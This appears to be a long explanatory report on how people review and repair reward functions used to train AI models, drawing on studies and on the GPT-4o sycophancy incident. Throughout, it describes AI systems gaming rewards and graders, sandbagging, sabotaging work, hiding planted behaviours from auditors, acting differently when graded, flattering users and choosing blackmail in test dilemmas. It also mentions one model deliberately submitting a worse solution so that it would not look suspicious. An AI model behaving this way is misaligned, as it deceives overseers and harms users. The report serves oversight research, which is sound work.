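With 11 participants and a very small grid, the study gives only a rough idea of the size of the benefit. The expert's ranking was also perfect, because the researchers generated it from the true measure. At a real review gate, someone has to watch and rank the runs, which takes time and introduces mistakes. The runs also have to include the kind of behaviour for which the reward is wrong. If none of the 12 runs contains a crash, the score cannot show that the crash penalty is too low.

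### Answers that persuade people

Reviewers have a harder job when training has favoured responses that people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements of language models' outputs before and after such training. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage was correct. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

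The rewards used in training imitated human approval. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, people approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. For wrong answers to questions about passages, the share rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with another.

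The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being careless. But those programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. On the passages, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

The 2026 ICLR Blogposts critique *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious flaws in this set-up. The training code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answers to about 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could reward only what sounded right. When the critics reran one of the three settings with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training instead of staying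 flat. They did not repeat the human judgements or rerun the programming task, but they noted that its tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

The original numbers are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training makes a model misleading. But they suggest what can happen when a model cannot earn approval honestly, which the critics accept as a real risk. Developers could create the same conditions by accident if they train a model on problems that neither it nor its graders can solve.

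### Faults that people notice and tests miss

People can object to something that nobody thought to measure. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tests this with four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. They reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with automatic tests. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

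The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Some changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem. A developer who rewards only passing the tests would give full reward to all of these changes, so a few hours with the maintainers could reveal several missing reward terms.

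The maintainers' judgements were also noisy. METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and the maintainers accepted only about 68 percent of them. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence that a change is bad, though a pattern over hundreds of changes is stronger evidence. The AI models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments, so current models may well do better.

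OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares people with AI agents at checking coding tests for errors. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and identified 249.

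The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all the tasks, and the agents in 4.1 percent. Training on such tasks would reward a model for unfinished work. The comparison does not show which were right about each task. The engineers also saw only the tasks that the filter had picked out, and neither they nor the agents could have found faults in the other 445.

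People sometimes notice that something is wrong without being able to say what it is, as some expert testers did with GPT-4o before its release. Numerical tests cannot capture this kind of objection.

### Searching for a planted fault

In most reviews, nobody knows how many faults the reviewers missed. An auditing game avoids this problem by having one team plant a fault in a model and another look for it. In a game Anthropic ran in 2025, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and hide this aim, and teams of people tried to discover the aim.

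People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the company had AI agents play it many times instead. Later games have varied both the fault and the searchers:

- Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained some models to score worse on tests than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. They gave other models odd but harmless habits as decoys.
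- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data.
- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained the models not to confess.

| Game | Models | Who searched | Result |
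|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One with a hidden aim | AI agents | Found it in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
| Taylor and colleagues | Two sandbagging, three harmless | Three or four people with software tools | Judged one of five correctly, then two of five |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Three saboteurs, two harmless | One person with an AI agent | Judged all five correctly |
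| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 with hidden behaviours | An AI agent with up to ten guesses per model | About 37%, or over 50% with the best tools |

The people in the sandbagging game did worse than chance on their first attempt. They judged one of the five models correctly, whereas tossing a coin for each would get two or three right on average. They had 160 hours, but missed one sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones, whose odd habits looked suspicious. For the second attempt they had another 80 hours and could train the models, which helped them find the sandbagging model they had missed.

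The sabotage game went much better, partly because its models did not try to hide what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. An AI agent produced and summarised about 2,100 transcripts, but its summary and average scores still revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had marked individual transcripts from the other two as sabotage, but this evidence got lost among thousands of less serious oddities. The human auditor found it within two hours by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Average scores can hide a rare, serious fault in any review.

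AI agents also have trouble with behaviour that appears only in certain conditions. In AuditBench, the agent easily found flattery, which showed up in almost every response. It usually failed to notice when a model gave glowing feedback only to researchers from Anthropic, until it had a tool that made the model write sample user messages. Some of these messages mentioned working at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. A coding assistant that cut corners only for users who seemed unable to read code would be similarly hard to catch.

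Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to make use of good evidence. A tool might reliably turn up signs of the planted behaviour, but the agent would use the tool only a few times, follow a false lead, or dismiss the behaviour as an unimportant quirk. Anthropic's agents also tended to fix on an early idea, so pooling many separate attempts helped. Searching the training data was important to success in that game, and an outside assessor may not have access to that data.

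Researchers planted all these faults knowing that someone would look for them. An accidental reward error might be easier to find because nobody has tried to hide it, or harder because reviewers have no particular reason to suspect it.

### Does help from AI make people better reviewers?

An AI assistant can read far more than a person, but people may simply accept its conclusions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, measured both effects. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right 87.7 percent of the time. People working alone were right 75.1 percent of the time, or 80.6 percent when the researchers combined their answers by majority vote.

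People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences it was least confident about, scoring 71.3 percent to the AI's 60.5 percent. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy by only 1.6 points, to 89.3 percent, because those sentences made up just 15 percent of the total.

The researchers then gave separate groups different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations scored 79.3 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the scores were 64.0 and 61.5 percent. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored about 86 percent when it was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent with the quotations alone and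 a majority vote.

This benefit disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, people from the same pool scored 82.7 percent without help on the full set of sentences, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain ones. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered their overall accuracy. Developers who add an AI assistant at a review gate therefore need to keep measuring whether it helps.

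Checking facts is simpler than checking a reward, since a quotation can often show whether a claim is true. The finding still suggests showing reviewers the suspicious line of code, or the program that passed the tests when it should have failed, and withholding the AI's opinion until they have formed their own. OpenAI's engineers followed a similar process, judging each programming task from its description, tests and reference solution before they looked at the automatic analysis.

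### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. Researchers have studied it in many settings where people oversee algorithms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), who asked people to make pretrial decisions from case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened their racial disparity because people anchored on the number.

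The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A review gate may similarly discourage objections if approving takes one click but objecting requires a written report.

The strength of the bias varies between groups. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public identified aircraft with advice from AI. One group followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the other 9.0 percent. The experiment did not measure how often people overlook a problem because the AI did not flag it, which may be the greater danger at a review gate.

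*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks. All four studies that did not find bias used experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. Professional reward reviewers may therefore resist the bias better than typical experiment participants, provided they have the time and a reason to look closely.

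Reviewers also need to know what their job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops in which people oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by regrading every test by hand. They came to prefer more selective strategies, such as checking tests with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and cases where a few points decided whether a student passed. A reviewer with two million training responses has to be selective from the start.

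### When the next model behaves differently

Reviewers' approval covers only the model they examined, and a more capable model trained on the same reward may exploit a fault that the earlier one did not. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of varying ability on faulty proxy rewards. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In some environments, the true reward fell suddenly once agents passed a certain level of ability.

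In one simulation of traffic joining a motorway, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Less capable agents let the cars merge. More capable agents held cars on the slip road, which kept traffic on the main road moving fast but left those cars stuck. Someone who reviewed the weaker agents would have seen acceptable driving and had no reason to expect the change.

These agents were tiny by current standards, and the study gives no way to predict when a language model might change in this way. But it does show that a run of good reviews of weaker models is a poor guide to how a much stronger one will behave. The fault was in the reward from the start, so a reviewer who compared the reward with the goal, as well as watching the cars, could have found it before any agent exploited it.

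### When a model behaves well for its grader

A model may also behave well only because it is being reviewed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term reward-seeking for a model that acts on what it has learned about how its grader assigns rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, such a model gives the same responses as one that follows its developers' intentions, so reviewers cannot tell the two apart by reading those responses.

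The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

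They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of the same reinforcement learning run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. To compare changes from different starting points, the researchers generally use log-odds:

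gap = ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates for the two copies. On this scale, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. A reviewer who saw only the late version in the last column would have found it more honest than the early one.

The grader's influence also grew, on average, across 14 coding tests about harmless style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. To check their method, the researchers trained other models to please a particular party, such as users or company leaders, and the method correctly identified which party each model followed. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the results do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The trend also varied in strength between tests.

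If a model adapts to whoever is grading it, adding reviewers may not help, because the reviewers at every gate could miss the same errors. Asking the model about its grader is also unreliable. Some models recognised a test when researchers simply stated the conflicting preferences in a prompt. GPT-5.5, for example, identified the conflict as a trap and then wrote the code that the user wanted.

Reviewers can sometimes detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, explaining that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But reviewers cannot count on finding such a statement. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5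 percent of a sample of training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

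## What should follow when a review finds an error?

Suppose the coding assistant is still trained with weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.2 each for brevity and safety, and reviewers find that it often leaves out input checks. Leaving one out raises the brevity score by 0.2 and lowers the safety score by 0.1, so each omission earns a net 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02 points. The obvious repair is to deduct 0.05 points from any program without a check, which puts a program with a proper check 0.03 points ahead.

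But a one-line check that accepts every input would also avoid the deduction. If that line lowers the brevity score by 0.05, the program loses 0.01 points but avoids losing 0.05, so it scores higher than a program with the proper check. The brevity term also rewards the assistant for deleting other useful code, such as error messages. Raising the deduction to 0.7 points would let a program that has a check but fails every test outscore a working program without one.

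Changing the weights to 0.1 for brevity and 0.3 for safety, as in the earlier example, works better. With no separate deduction, a proper check gains 0.03 points for safety and loses 0.02 for brevity, while the useless line gains nothing, provided that the safety model distinguishes the two checks. Error messages remain at risk because no term rewards them.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it suits | Main risk |
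|---|---|---|
| Add a penalty | Software can recognise the fault reliably | The model learns to satisfy the detector, or gives up something else |
| Change a weight | The terms measure the right things in the wrong proportions | Every other trade-off shifts too |
| Remove a term | The term does more harm than good | The fault it was meant to prevent comes back |
| Correct the grader | The tests reward the wrong behaviour | Other loopholes remain |
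| Retrain from an earlier version | The model has already learned a bad habit | Cost, and the loss of useful learning |
| Add an instruction | A released system needs a quick fix | The reward stays wrong, and the instruction has side effects |

A repair has to address the specific cause of an error. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. The team originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a negative reward. The team removed this loophole by counting invalid calls as failures.

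Another fault came from rewarding only the edits that Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. The team wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, and a penalty for questions would have discouraged that. They noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and adjusted the reward until the rate stabilised.

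If the grader is at fault, changing the reward weights will not help. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that coding agents passed the tests by copying published fixes for the bugs they were supposed to solve. The developers responded partly by preparing the training environments more carefully and auditing them during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its developers deleted project history that could reveal the answer and tested each submission in a separate environment so that a model could not tamper with the grader. A second model examined the submissions that passed, and any it judged to be hacks received zero reward.

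Giving a hack zero reward is a stronger response than deducting a fixed amount, because a successful hack may still score well after the deduction. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained small models in a coding environment where they could cheat. Without any countermeasure, one model cheated 99.9 percent of the time and solved only 1.2 percent of the problems. Scaling down the training signal from suspected hacks worked better than subtracting a fixed amount from it. The researchers attribute this to scaling having the most effect on the hacks with the highest rewards.

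Correcting the reward may not undo what a model has already learned. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the RLHF procedure four times, collecting new preferences in each round. Reward hacking became less severe with each round but never disappeared, and most methods improved little after the third. Fitting each new reward model to the preferences from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the language model from its original version each time was reliable, whereas models that continued from a later version often failed to recover from early hacking. The language model had only 410 million parameters, and a larger model supplied the preferences in place of human judges.

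Adding an instruction is the fastest repair because it needs no training. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that went wrong in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so the company told its coding tool to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal tests showed no harm. After the release, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests with individual lines of the instructions removed, and found that this line lowered performance by 3 percent on one of them. It withdrew the line after four days. A brevity term in the reward could have done similar damage, but reversing it would have required retraining.

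Developers can also add instructions to the training prompts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers used these prompts to tell models exactly how to cheat the grader. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated nearly every time, but almost stopped once the researchers removed the instruction. The models had apparently learned to cheat only when told about the loophole. Developers can use this method only for loopholes they know about, and a user might later write something similar to the training prompt, which could trigger the cheating.

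### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these repairs start from a fault that someone has seen. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a way to guard against faults that nobody has seen yet. A designer usually checks a reward in a few situations, so it is good evidence of what the designer wants there and poor evidence of what they want anywhere else. Their method has four steps:

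1. List many rewards that the designer might have intended.
2. Work out what behaviour the written reward produces in the situations the designer had in mind.
3. Give each candidate a probability according to how well it explains the designer's choice.
4. In a new situation, choose a plan that does acceptably under all the plausible candidates.

The third step assumes that designers are fairly good at their job:

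P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × U),

where U is how much the behaviour from step 2 would be worth under the intended reward, and β is how competent the designer is. Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all the rewards the designer could have written turns it into a probability.

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on a map with two routes, one along 6 squares of path and one over 4 squares of grass. The written reward is −1 for each square of path and −3 for each square of grass, so the robot takes the path, which scores −6 instead of −12. For simplicity, assume that the designer could have written only this reward or one that sends the robot over the grass, and that β is 0.5. A designer who intended the written values would choose the written reward with probability e⁻³ ÷ (e⁻³ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.95. If the designer cared more about sparing the path and intended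 the two values to be swapped, that probability would be e⁻⁹ ÷ (e⁻⁹ + e⁻²), or about 0.0009.

The robot then meets ice, which the designer never considered. It can cross 3 squares of ice or go around it on 8 squares of path. The table compares four candidate rewards that were equally likely before the robot saw the written reward.

| Path | Grass | Ice | Probability | Cross the ice | Go round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
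| −1 | −3 | −20 | 33% | −60 | −8 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 33% | 0 | −8 |
| −1 | −3 | +20 | 33% | +60 | −8 |
| −3 | −1 | 0 | 0.03% | 0 | −24 |

The written reward gives no value for ice, so a robot that takes it literally counts ice as 0 and crosses it. The test map had no ice, so the first three candidates all lead to the same behaviour there. The map therefore cannot distinguish them, but it almost rules out the fourth.

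An uncertain robot still crosses the ice if it maximises its average score, because crossing averages about 0 points over the candidates and going round averages about −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot maximise its worst-case score. It then goes round, because it could lose 60 points by crossing but at most 24 by going round.

A drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid ice that its owner liked. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because the zero of a reward is arbitrary and moving it can change which plan looks safest. The best results came from comparing each plan with what the robot would typically have met during training.

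Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grids in which lava appeared only after training. When the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each square and no signal for lava, but it still avoided lava much better than a robot that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the known types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The rewards were weighted sums, the researchers generated them without human designers, and the method had to solve a planning problem many times.

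For the coding assistant, the equivalent of ice might be a command that deletes a customer's records. If its developers tested the reward only on short, self-contained programs, their approval of it is not evidence that deleting records is acceptable. Even without the calculation, they could list the situations they had considered, perhaps in a Reward Report, and have the assistant ask for permission in any other situation.

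### Asking the designer

Caution does not reveal what the designer intended, but asking the designer the right question can. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is designing a reward for an agent that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks the best flight on offer, a $7 non-stop. But she forgets to penalise overnight flights because the agent has never wrongly chosen one, and it later buys a cheap overnight flight.

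Her reward reveals which flight she likes best, but not how she ranks the others. The method therefore has her choose between two rewards, one that would lead the agent to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, so the agent learns that she will pay more to avoid flying overnight. At each step, the method selects the question whose answer should most reduce the agent's uncertainty.

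In tests with simulated people, even randomly chosen small questions did better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions did better still. The tasks were choosing among 100 invented flights and moving round a 10-by-10 grid. Krasheninnikov and colleagues add that questions should be timely; for example, a household robot should not ask about wall colour while baking a cake.

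*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a system that suggests situations to the designer instead of rewards. The designer writes a reward for a few driving scenes, and the system looks for a new scene from which it would learn the most about what the designer wants. The current reward tends to fail in these new scenes. The designer revises the reward to suit the new scene, and the process repeats.

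Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own university tried this on a simplified task, merging a car into another lane. Over four rounds, the suggested scenes led to rewards that produced fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than random scenes or the most crowded ones. Crowded scenes were less useful because earlier revisions had usually dealt with them already. In some suggested scenes the car narrowly missed another vehicle. This broke none of the seven rules the researchers were counting, but a person could see it was wrong.

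A similar tool could help at a review gate by proposing the programming tasks on which the coding assistant's plausible rewards disagree most. It would need a supply of realistic tasks and a quick way to predict how the assistant would behave under each reward. He and Dragan say that running reinforcement learning for every candidate reward would be impractical, and they leave the problem open.

### When the designer is wrong about the world

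These methods assume that some reward captures what the designer wants. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) shows that there may be no such reward if the designer misunderstands the system's surroundings. In its example, one switch leads to a safe outcome and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer mixes them up. Any reward that looks right to the designer then makes the agent press the unsafe switch.

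Their method tries to recover what the person expected to happen. It uses the written reward and the person's beliefs about the world to work out which states every optimal plan would visit and which states none would. The first group must include everything the person wants the agent to reach, and the second everything they want it to avoid. The agent then looks for a plan that, in the real world, visits every state in the first group and none in the second. If there is no such plan, it asks the person about the states that rule one out, with questions such as "do I need to avoid this?"

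On five kinds of grid, none larger than 12 by 12, the method needed about 1 to 14 questions on average and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design that could not ask questions usually broke at least one expectation. The comparison favours the new method because it also received an accurate description of the person's mistaken beliefs and truthful answers to its questions.

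This kind of error can also arise with coding assistants, for example if developers believe that a test command runs on a copy of a database when it changes the live one. Reviewers will not find the fault by adjusting the reward weights, because the reward would be fine if the developers' belief were true. None of the experiments with these methods involved a language model, so the methods are more useful for suggesting questions to reviewers than as ready-made tools.

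### Updating the reward at intervals

An incomplete reward can be safe for a while, even though optimising it without limit eventually drives every omitted attribute to its lowest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that people can keep gaining from such a reward if they revise it often enough. In their content recommender example, the squares of four attributes could add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality both start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. Rewarding only revenue and engagement quality helps at first. If the system lowers the other two attributes equally, all four reach 5 and the total rises to 20. If nobody then revises the reward, the total eventually falls to 14.1, below where it started.

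The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the reward. If it could waste resources, the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.
- At each update, people reward the attributes that would add most to their true utility for the resources used. In the example, these are always the lowest ones.
- The system changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates.
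- People can always change the reward or switch the system off.

If the system can also hold the omitted attributes steady, a suitable series of updates leads to the best possible outcome. The second condition is the hardest to meet. Designers left well-being out of the reward because they could not measure it, so they may not notice when it has fallen too far. The third is becoming harder to meet as training speeds up. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, and its automatic tests can keep up more easily than people reconsidering the reward can.

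### Keeping some tests out of training

If developers respond to a failed test by training the model on similar cases until it passes, the test can become much less informative. Suppose 10 percent of candidate models have a serious fault, and a test catches 80 percent of them without ever failing a sound model. A model that passes has a 2.2 percent chance of being faulty. Now suppose training teaches faulty models to pass 95 percent of the time without removing the fault. A model that passes then has about a 9.5 percent chance of being faulty, close to the original 10 percent.

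Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured something close to this at Anthropic. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22 percent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

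However, training on cases like the blackmail test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had received some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, so a reviewer who had only that test would have thought the problem was solved. But in very different situations, the model misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

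Broader training carried over better than training on test-like cases. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the assistant has nothing to gain by cheating. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the model also did better in an audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although few of the stories resembled the test.

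Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as one known trick for bypassing a model's safeguards. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encourages it. If the coding assistant's brevity term rewards insecure code, training in good character may work against the reward, and developers should correct the term as well.

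Developers have the most reason to leave a test out of training when a failure might be a symptom of a wider problem. If the coding assistant exposes passwords in database programs, its developers could train on some of those programs and keep others back to check whether it had merely memorised the examples. To check for a wider problem, they would also need a different kind of test, such as whether the assistant protects customers' addresses in a web form.

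Repeatedly using a test to check repairs can make it less reliable, even if developers don't train on it. If they try 20 useless repairs, each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. Reviewers can limit this by using their most trusted test only on a version the developers are ready to release, and by writing new cases after each failure. The developers then get less detail about what went wrong, so repairs take longer.

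## What do failures in released models show?

OpenAI used several reward terms and several kinds of review for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. But the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough detail to separate faults in the reward from faults in the review.

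### A reward for being liked

The update added a reward term based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This data looked useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI commonly tests such changes separately before combining them in one model, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. When combined, small effects can add up to a large one. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary reward, and each of three changes makes flattery worth 0.4 points more. A flattering answer then still loses 0.6 points with any one change, but gains 0.2 with all three. These numbers are invented,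 because OpenAI has published neither its reward weights nor a breakdown of each change's contribution.

A shorter post from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Someone who asks about a business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and regret the advice a year later, but the feedback button records only the first reaction.

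Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these clicks and that it was too easy for GPT-4o to exploit. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning always favours the simplest of several rewards. That is too strong, since the outcome also depends on the weights and the difficulty of the main task, but Li and colleagues' experiments with brevity rewards show how an easy term can displace the main one. Lambert also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. The ChatGPT users who clicked the buttons were nearly always judging answers to their own questions, whereas a paid rater has little stake in whether a stranger's business plan is brilliant.

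### How the update passed review

| Review | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Passed |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to use, in the judgement of people who knew the Model Spec well | Some testers thought it slightly off |
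| User trial | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |

No release test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not part of the release process. Even without access to the trained model, a reviewer could have compared the new reward term with the Model Spec and asked whether rewarding user approval would also reward flattery, and which test would detect it.

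The user trial was a poor check on this reward because one of the trial's measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the reward used. The model was trained to earn approval and did, so the trial could confirm that training had worked but was weak evidence that the reward was right.

The trial may even have added to the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers made many versions of the update and gave trial users a handful that had scored highest on intelligence and safety. The winning version, known inside the company as HH, was the one users preferred and were more likely to return to daily. If flattery brings people back, picking the most popular version favours flattery, whatever the training reward was.

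Accounts differ on what the expert testers noticed. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to praise users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

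Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results. But they imply different remedies. Testers who can report only a vague unease need managers who will investigate it. If the testers had already identified the fault, then the review had worked and the mistake was the decision to release.

OpenAI went ahead with the release because users in the trial had responded well, but a week later called this "the wrong call". Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and sees the decision as an example of AI researchers' common habit of trusting what they can measure over a gut feeling. When so many scores are good, it is easy to assume that they cover everything important.

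Lambert also rejects the suspicion, apparently common among respected people in the field, that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the backlash. The newspaper investigation found no such plan, but it did find that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure by April 2025. If flattery raises the measure a company uses to choose between versions, the company can select a flattering model without intending to.

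### The rollback and the promised changes

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

That earlier version, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify as an update from late March, had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included this one, were too sycophantic. Rolling back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less likely to validate whatever users said.

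The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases, but the cases are a reason to take milder versions of the fault seriously too.

OpenAI promised several changes to its reviews:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.
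- It would block a launch on the strength of indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch and comment on it directly.
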